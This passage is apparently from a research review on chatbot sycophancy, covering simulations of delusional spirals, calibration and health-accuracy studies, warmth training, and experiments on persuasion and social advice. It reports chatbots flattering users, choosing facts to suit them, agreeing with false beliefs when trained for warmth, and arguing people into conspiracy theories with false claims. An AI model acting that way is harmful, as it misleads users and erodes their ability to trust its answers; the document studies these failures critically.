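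An inventing bot both flatters and misinforms, so Chandra and colleagues also ran one that made up facts at random, whatever the user had said. The random bot also caused spirals, but with an unaware user it caused fewer than the flattering one at every rate above zero. With an informed user it generally caused fewer too, except at rates of 0.8 and above, where random inventions are harder for her to detect than flattering ones. This comparison is their best evidence that flattery does harm apart from the misinformation. The factual bot is further evidence, since every statement it makes would pass a fact-check. A chatbot that searches the web and links to genuine sources can still mislead in this way if it chooses the sources to suit the user.

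Awareness helps most when flattery is heavy, because the informed user notices that the replies echo what she has just said and stops giving them weight. Against the inventing bot, her rate of spirals falls once the flattery rate reaches 0.6. Her confidence also stays near 50 per cent, which is correct when the source is useless. Awareness helps less when the bot flatters only sometimes, because it is truthful often enough to earn some trust and she can't tell which replies deserve it. It also helps less against the factual bot, which misleads informed users more often than the inventing bot does. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. They compare this with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

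These failures are necessarily small. If a user starts at even odds and has a correct model of her source, probability theory gives her at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood, averaged over the flattery rates she thought possible. That is little more than the 1 in 100 chance of error that being 99 per cent sure already allows for. The effect is large for the unaware user, who reasons correctly but wrongly assumes that the bot picks its facts at random. The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" fits her reasoning better than her starting assumption.

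Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The warning is reasonable. However, the simulated rates come from settings they describe as plausible but arbitrary, so multiplying those rates by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a meaningful estimate. Real people may also do worse than the simulated informed user, who knows exactly how the bot chooses its replies and never wants it to be right. The users in two widely reported cases came to suspect flattery but carried on regardless.

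Konigsberg adds a friend, who talks to the user for ten rounds after the user has talked to the bot and treats her as an ordinary honest informant. When the bot always flatters and can make things up, the friend of an unaware user ends up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the bot had been impartial. Informed users almost never spiral in this version (under 0.2 per cent), but at the higher flattery rates they pass on 85 to 95 per cent as much distortion as unaware users do. Konigsberg reads this as a quiet bias that the friend can't detect. Much of it may simply be a lack of information, because a user who rightly discounts a useless bot has little to pass on, whereas the user in the comparison has learnt the truth from an impartial one. Limiting the bot to true statements cuts the effect on the friend by about 85 per cent, and when the user is also informed, the effect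 is too small to measure.

### Confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The chatbot in their model produces an example of what the user would see if her hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most flattering fact. She mistakes the example for a sample of the real world.

Suppose she is 70 per cent sure of A, with B as the only alternative, and examples favour the hypothesis behind them 60 per cent of the time. She puts forward A in 70 per cent of cases, so an example favouring A arrives with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 per cent. It raises her confidence in A to 77.8 per cent. An example favouring B lowers it to 60.9 per cent. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is 70 per cent, which is where she began. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any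 set of hypotheses:

average of P(h | old data and new example) = P(h | old data)

This is because the chatbot supplies examples at exactly the rates she already expected. The true state of the world is not part of the calculation, so it cannot affect the result.

As examples accumulate, no single user stays at the average of 70 per cent. Of 100 such users, about 70 will eventually become almost certain of A and about 30 almost certain of B, regardless of which is true. A chatbot that ignored their hypotheses and drew its examples from the world would have led nearly all of them to the right answer. Each user has tested an idea and seen the examples support it, but would have seen the same with the other idea.

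### The number game

To see whether people behave like this, Batista and Griffiths adapted the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people can easily guess a narrower one, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

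The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the number sequence it showed. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 in the confirming version and 2-8-14 in the disconfirming version. Both sequences obey the real rule, so even the confirming chatbot gave true examples, much like the factual bot in the simulations. A third version presented random even numbers from a fixed list. The default chatbot had instructions to run the game but none about choosing sequences, and an "agreeable" one had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically.

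Of those who gave a final answer, 29.5 per cent found the rule with random sequences, compared with 14.1 per cent with the disconfirming chatbot, 11.8 with the agreeable one, 8.4 with the confirming one and 5.9 with the default. On average, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming one and 56.8 with random sequences.

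The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is too large to put down to chance, although the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. One of their main predictions was that the confirming and disconfirming versions would differ in how many people found the rule, but the difference was not significant. Batista and Griffiths describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their margin for equivalence in discovery was nearly 12 percentage points, twice the default's success rate. People also dropped out unevenly, with a final confidence rating missing for 16.1 per cent of the random group and 1.8 per cent of the confirming group.

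The experiment also had no group that played without a chatbot choosing the examples, so it cannot show that the default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone. The random list was an unusually good source, because the researchers knew the rule and every example on the list fit it. It is also unclear whether flattery explains the default chatbot's result. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it, which would be ordinary instruction-following. People using the chatbot told to praise them were no less likely to find the rule than people using the default, so a warm tone probably did not hide the rule. The result supports the proof's narrower claim that examples chosen to fit a guess make the guess look better than it is.

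### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In both models the user hears only from the chatbot. Adding other sources could weaken the result a great deal, depending on how strong their evidence is. Twelve net confirmations amount to odds of 130 to 1, but seeing a neighbour unlock the grey car with his keys might outweigh them.

Weak evidence helps much less. Once a user is sure of the false view, a factual bot that always flatters gives her on average 0.28 more supporting than opposing facts per round. One impartial fact from elsewhere offsets 0.2 of that, so she would need about three outside facts for every two rounds of chat to start moving away from the false view. With a bot that invents facts, she would need more than five per round. These calculations also assume that she treats outside facts as fairly as the bot's, and a person deep in a delusional spiral may not.

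Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, study the pull of evidence with an equation from physics. They let H stand for the logarithm of the user's odds on the false view, so that H is zero when she is undecided. In the symmetrical case,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Here r measures how strongly the user's own judgement draws her back towards the middle, and a is the strength of the flattery, defined as the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her taste for being echoed. When H is near zero, sinh H is almost equal to H, so a slight leaning fades if a is less than 2r and grows if a is greater. Above that threshold, she settles into one of two firm convictions. Strong, authentic evidence can still pull her out, but in the model it reaches her through sources that the bot retrieves, and if the bot picks sources to suit her, the evidence becomes more flattery.

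Nobody has measured a or r in a real person, so the threshold only describes how such a process could behave. The equation also makes a user with no taste for flattery safe by definition, since a is then zero, while the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model still runs a small risk. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) applies this kind of model to networks with tipping points. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an undecided user open several separate chats, express a slightly different leaning in each, and see whether the bot backs them all. This advice does not depend on the physics.

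Whether the question is yes-or-no matters less, because the proof by Batista and Griffiths works with any number of hypotheses. Adding more possible answers therefore does not protect the user. Bayes' rule is harder to apply to verdicts on worth. For the man who lost his jobs, someone would have to say how much more likely his history is if he is a failure than if he is not, and there is no agreed way to set that number. The models do apply to the factual part of his question, such as why his last employer let him go.

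The flattery rate is unlikely to be constant, and letting it vary could make matters better or worse. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company that wants its AI model to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the topics it advertises. In the paper, answers are estimates on a scale. A well-informed source moves further from the user's existing view because it has better evidence. A weaker model trying to look well informed should therefore exaggerate how far its answers are from that view, which is the opposite of flattery. This remains the best policy if users check all answers equally often, even if they check every one. Flattery helps the company only when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, because an answer near the user's own view is then less likely to be checked.

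If that is right, flattery varies by topic and partly reflects users' own habits, and people could reduce the incentive by checking some of the answers they already agree with. Cheng and Reshidi describe what would be optimal for a company in theory, but give no evidence that any company trains its models this way. The rate of flattery may also change within a conversation. In chat records from 19 people, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that the strongest influence sustaining delusions was the chatbot's influence on itself, so a theory that assumes a fixed rate may understate the danger of very long exchanges.

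The ideal user also wants to know the truth. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, point out that a person who tells a chatbot "I think my neighbor is watching me" may be investigating or looking for agreement, and the sentence is the same either way. They extended the simulation by Chandra and colleagues with software that detects when a user's beliefs are hardening quickly and pushes the user back towards doubt. With this software, 0.8 per cent of simulated truth-seekers spiralled, compared with 38.7 per cent of validation-seekers. Part of this gap is built into the simulation, which makes validation-seekers resist the push.

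A version that returned users to an earlier, less certain state cut spirals overall from 53.6 to 9.0 per cent, using a lower threshold of 90 per cent confidence. Another version removed spirals entirely, but Beaumaster and Schrater reject it because it held everyone near 50 per cent and so prevented them from learning anything. A real chatbot cannot reset a person's belief directly, as a simulation can, and can only offer arguments that the person may ignore.

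The most serious challenge to the models is an experiment with people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either after chatting with an AI or without a chat. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants with opposite leanings made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3 per cent of whom had predicted that the chats would push these participants further apart.

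A chatbot instructed to flatter more brought people together less, but even then they did not end up significantly further apart than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. People who used AI at least weekly moved towards each other by about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the rest. This fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The chatbot also gave people information they lacked, and they became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

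This is strong evidence against the assumption that an agreeable chatbot contributes nothing but agreement. It is weaker evidence against delusional spirals, because the chats lasted about three minutes and concerned low-stakes decisions. The simulations also allow for both results at once. If a factual bot flatters in fewer than about 40 per cent of rounds, the facts it presents favour the truth on average, however sure the user is of the false view, so most users who start out leaning the wrong way will end up believing the truth. A few will still meet an unlucky run of facts and become 99 per cent sure of the false view, but an average over 1,500 people in three-minute chats would not reveal them.

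## Tests of whether fluent answers are true and whether readers can tell

Chandra and colleagues had to assume how often their simulated chatbot came across true information. With real chatbots, researchers can ask questions that have known answers and count the mistakes. They can also test whether the model assigns low confidence to its wrong answers and whether readers notice the errors, since either makes a wrong answer much less harmful.

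### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Researchers measure calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90 per cent. If 90 are correct, the model is well calibrated. If only 75 are correct, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a reader who believed the stated figure would expect 10 mistakes but get 25.

One subtraction is not enough when confidence varies. Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers at 60 per cent confidence and gets 75 of those right too. Its average confidence over all 200 answers is now 75 per cent, and so is its accuracy. The overconfidence has disappeared on paper, although both of the figures it gave were wrong by 15 points. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and average the size of the gaps:

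expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin × |accuracy − confidence|)

In this case the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 15 points.

Good calibration alone doesn't help a user find the mistakes. A model that is right three-quarters of the time and assigns 75 per cent confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but the user can't tell which answers are wrong. Confidence helps with this only if it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often report the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

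All of these measures need an answer key, so researchers cannot apply them to verdicts on worth.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, where they got 58.6 per cent right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, nearly all were underconfident.

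Puzzles and trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The test gives the model a person's sex and the age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability for any guess. With a margin of one year, the models' stated probability was 34.2 per cent and the real probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. The real probability rose by 82 points, but the stated probability rose by only 46.

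Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. This may simply be because confidence is a noisy signal, which changes less than accuracy does when a task gets harder. Stated confidence is therefore most inflated on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful to users. Anyone can see that LifeEval's task of guessing a death to within a year is hard, but the difficulty of saying why two colleagues stopped talking is less obvious.

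Some models were better calibrated than others. On LifeEval, the average confidence of five models marketed as reasoning models nearly matched their accuracy, at 53.5 per cent against 54.2. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5 per cent confidence and 52.8 per cent accuracy, and the worst of them, Claude Haiku 3, had 79.8 per cent confidence and 53.0 per cent accuracy. The reasoning models were mostly newer and larger, and Michael and colleagues also prompted the chat models to think step by step, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

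Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) also found fairly good results in a newer but very small test. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, they put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, which answered 91 and 90 correctly. A correct answer had higher self-reported confidence than a wrong one about 94 per cent of the time for Claude and 96 per cent for DeepSeek. Because each model made only eight or nine mistakes, these figures could easily change in a larger test.

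Meyer and colleagues also asked each question three more times, as a cautious user might. Two of Claude's eight mistakes and four of DeepSeek's nine came back in all three repeats. Asking again therefore exposes some errors but makes others look confirmed. When the researchers reworded their question about confidence without changing the answer, between 4 and 9 per cent of answers crossed a threshold of 80 per cent confidence.

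Some of the overconfidence comes from training a language model to be an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after that training. The training raised accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 3.7 points but also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of error. These results fit Vempala's argument that later training teaches models to guess instead of admitting ignorance, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

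They then showed each model a question with a right or wrong answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer, word for word, appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the models chose from verbal ratings such as "high" and "very high", the gap was 2.5 points for the largest model and more than 41 for one of the smallest, so it may be small in big commercial systems.

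Typing "are you sure?" under a chatbot's answer inflates its confidence in that answer. Moving the answer into the user's message cut the calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, which suggests pasting a doubtful answer into a new chat and asking whether it is right. It probably helps to present the answer as somebody else's suggestion, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users may otherwise approve it because it seems to be the user's own.

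### Accuracy on health questions

Health questions are closer than trivia to what people worry about, but grading the answers depends on human judgement. In February 2025, researchers put 50 prompts about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek, and rated the 250 answers for a study in BMJ Open. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they rated 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. The answers were consistently confident, with few caveats. The chatbots declined to answer only twice, and none produced a fully accurate list of references.

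The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they accept that this may have overstated the problem, so the figure of one half is not an error rate for everyday use. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Answers were much better when the prompt gave set options to choose from, and when the topic was vaccines or cancer.

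Plainer questions can give very different results. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* covers four chatbots of a similar age, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It reports no incorrect information or invented sources, although some links were broken or irrelevant.

All these chatbots are old by now. Results for 2026 models look better, but they come from narrow tests. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage of the wrist, 11 from each of four chatbots. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none was potentially harmful. Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the eight, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Eleven answers without such an error are still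 weak evidence of accuracy, because a chatbot that made errors in nearly a quarter of its answers would have a 5 per cent chance of giving 11 without one. But the split between products suggests that chatbots differ in how accurate they are on health, even in the same year and on the same topic.

Outright dangerous advice seems to be uncommon elsewhere too. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a systematic review of studies on braces and jaw treatment, found that the more likely problems were missing warnings and confident generalisations that ignored the individual patient. These are hard for a patient to notice because nothing in the text is plainly false. The review also found that the answers were usually easy to read, but that readability did not indicate whether they were clinically adequate.

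### What training for warmth does to accuracy

How friendly developers make a chatbot sound can affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy and validation while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They compared the warm versions with the original models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

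The warm versions made more mistakes on all four. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with rises of 4.9 on trivia and 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in its results. Even 7.4 points is a large increase, since the original models were wrong on only 4 to 35 per cent of questions.

The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the question came with a sentence expressing sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says how sorry it is and agrees.

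Almost any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt, neutral style. These models' error rates fell, stayed about the same, or rose by at most 3 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. A company that ran only those tests before releasing a friendlier version would probably not notice the problem.

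This is good evidence that making a model warmer can make it less accurate, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The training method was simple, the models date from 2024, and a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues think many makers of companion apps will use a similar training method, which is plausible because the method is cheap. Their main test questions had factual answers, but they also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

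### Why easy reading feels like truth

One reason readers miss errors is that people partly mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, for truth. Psychologists have known about this effect for decades.

This work began with a study of repetition, *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), in which Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the new ones did not. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and people read that ease as a sign that the sentence is true.

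In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe a statement that is easier to read, even when they are seeing it for the first time. They printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or were harder to read. People were slightly more likely to call the legible statements true, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were.

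People who know a subject can still be misled by fluent statements about it. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt that Scotsmen wear, made it more believable even to people who knew the right answer. People seem to rely first on how easy a statement is to take in, and only sometimes check it against what they remember. They can do better when prompted. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people thought "woes unite foes" a more accurate description of human behaviour than "woes unite enemies", but not when told to separate the wording from the claim.

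These experiments used single sentences about things people had little stake in, so applying the results to chatbots takes some inference. A reader who treats fluency as a sign of truth will overrate a chatbot's answers most where the chatbot is least reliable. Repetition may also matter, because someone who asks the same worried question every night and gets the same reassurance will find it more familiar each time without learning anything new. However, chatbot prose is not always easy to read. The answers in the BMJ Open audit scored as difficult, at about the level of a college graduate. The formula behind that score counts the length of words and sentences, so it misses the orderly structure that makes a long answer feel easy to follow.

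### What readers think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. Participants read the model's answers to factual questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers could also see the probability the model computed for each answer, but the participants could not.

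The participants overestimated the accuracy of the answers. The model's internal probabilities were closer to the real success rate than the participants' estimates were, and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might assign its answer a 55 per cent chance of being right, then write three tidy paragraphs supporting it without mentioning that uncertainty. A reader might then put the chance at 80 per cent.

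Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but the answers were no more accurate and readers were no better at telling which were right. Unlike a person who is bluffing, a language model does not soon run out of things to say. Explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, so readers do respond to signs of doubt when they get them. The study used old models, and today's make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but there is no obvious reason why long explanations would have become less persuasive.

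### When readers can look things up

A user with a browser can check whether a chatbot's answer is true. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

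Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Which question they were answering and whether the chatbot was right made almost no difference. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out over the six questions. In ordinary use, where a chatbot is right far more than half the time, the same trust would usually help.

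Looking at more websites did not make people more accurate, which is less surprising given that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which the web itself is confusing. For example, they asked which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Their answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many pages name Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the most common misleading answers in the search results, so someone who found a page that agreed with the chatbot would naturally have stopped there. The experiment shows that a quick search can fail on a tricky question, but not that searching is generally useless. People who tended to consult other AI tools did score higher, though the study does not establish whether the tools were the reason.

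When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. However, the warm version's users were not significantly less accurate. This is possible because each question had two other wrong options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another.

Warmth probably makes people agree with a chatbot a little more whether it is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth raised agreement significantly only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right and narrowly missed significance. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, since people rated even the neutral version as fairly warm.

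Together with the training results, this means that a warm style can make the model wrong more often and can make readers more willing to accept its answers. The evidence for the first effect is considerably stronger.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

People can find health advice more credible when they think it comes from a human expert than from an AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults written conversations in which a fictional patient got health advice, and told each participant that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" built on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The two AI ratings did not differ significantly, so the study found no credibility benefit from the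 medical label.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read unexpected advice that was accurate for the patient in the story, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. They rated the expected advice at 3.46 and the unexpected advice at 3.12. The difference was more than twice as large for chest pain as for a question about diet and cholesterol, and it did not depend on the source. Caution about an unexpected claim is sensible when a mistake could be fatal. But a reader who judges advice this way will also find it easy to believe a chatbot that confirms their suspicions, and the woman with the grey car already expected to hear that something was wrong.

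People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Landrum and colleagues suggest that an AI nurse offers medical knowledge without the medical establishment, which would appeal to people who prefer to manage their own health. If so, the people most inclined to defer to a medical chatbot may include those least likely to check its advice with a doctor. Participants judged advice to a fictional patient, and may well respond differently to advice about their own chest pain.

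### Talking people out of false beliefs and into them

Chatbots can talk people out of mistaken beliefs, which shows that readers do not believe only what fits their expectations. The best evidence concerns people who believe conspiracy theories, whose minds little earlier research had managed to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to each person with evidence tailored to their case. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

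Follow-up work suggests that participants did not simply defer to a machine they took to be neutral and all-knowing. Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed* reports that the conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to another person. They also worked when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change participants' minds. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational focus on evidence, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

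Flattery does not seem to be necessary either, so developers worried about false beliefs need not build it into a chatbot. In an interview in To Vima, David Rand described experiments, not yet written up, in which an affirming chatbot and a neutral one were equally effective and a condescending one did somewhat worse.

A method that persuades people with arguments might work for any conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,724 Americans in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.7 when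 it argued for it. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, after reading about supposed classified documents and laboratory findings.

Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the theory just as readily when instructed to, and raised belief by a similar amount, 11.9 points.

Participants rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative than the accurate one, with stronger arguments and newer information, and they thought it no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more with the misleading chatbot, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37 for the accurate one. Costello and colleagues point out that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly believable, so the chatbot that argued for it was also agreeing with them. It is therefore hard to tell whether participants liked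 the false content or the agreement, but either way their ratings did not protect them from being misled.

Arguing for the truth did have one advantage, in that it produced large shifts more often. The chatbot that argued against the theory moved 16 per cent of its participants by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent for the chatbot that argued for it. False arguments more often produced a small shift, enough to make people think the theory might have some truth to it.

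The new beliefs were also easy to undo, at least straight away. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief dropped by 17.7 points, to slightly below where it had started. This shows that people were still open to evidence. It is weaker evidence of what happens outside a laboratory, where nobody tells users that an answer was false and they may have believed it for months.

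In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, which suggests that much of the misleading chatbot's success depended on false claims. The instruction would not stop someone who controls the chatbot and wants it to mislead. It also still allows the model to choose true facts that suit one side, which was enough to mislead some of the simulated users.

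## Experiments on how agreeable answers change views of oneself and others

Researchers can study a chatbot's answer to "was I in the wrong?" by comparing it with other people's answers and measuring how it affects the person who receives it, even though they cannot mark it as they would a trivia answer. Cheng and colleagues used both methods in their study of social sycophancy, published in *Science* in March 2026.

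### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, a total of 11,587 prompts. Just over 3,000 were requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether the writer was to blame. Readers had blamed the writer in every post. The other 6,560 prompts were sentences describing something potentially harmful, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it.

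The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit quarrels. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A reader replied that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable.

For the other prompts, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that openly approved of the user's action, those that openly disapproved, and those that did neither. The main measure uses only the replies that took a side:

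action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, human replies affirmed the user's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models' replies did so between 77 and 94 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract says that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans, but 49 is roughly the gap in percentage points, and the models' average rate was more than twice the human rate.

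The formula leaves out about two-thirds of the human replies and between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's. When those replies are included, using the counts in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the models openly approved in 25 per cent of their replies, compared with 12 per cent for people, and openly disapproved in 3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for people. The larger difference is therefore in disapproval, which the models hardly ever expressed. Myra Cheng similarly told Stanford's news service (2026) that AI advice by default doesn't tell people they are wrong.

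The 51 per cent is harder to interpret because the models had to judge the Reddit quarrels with a bare verdict for or against the writer, and random verdicts would also have sided with the writer half the time. When the researchers let the models answer at length, the rate was 56 per cent. To tell leniency from poor judgement, one would need to know how often the same models blame writers whom readers had cleared. Leniency seems more likely, because the models rarely criticised people who asked for advice.

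The average endorsement rate for the sentences about harmful actions was 47 per cent, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. These rates also leave out most replies. GPT-5's rate was 57 per cent, but it took a clear side on only 502 sentences, so it openly approved of about 4 per cent of the whole set.

### Which humans to compare with

Nearly all the human replies to the requests for advice were highly rated Reddit comments, and professional columnists wrote only 39. People who comment on a stranger's problem online lose nothing by being blunt, and other readers may vote for bluntness because it is entertaining. These replies are therefore probably blunter than advice from a sister or a colleague would be.

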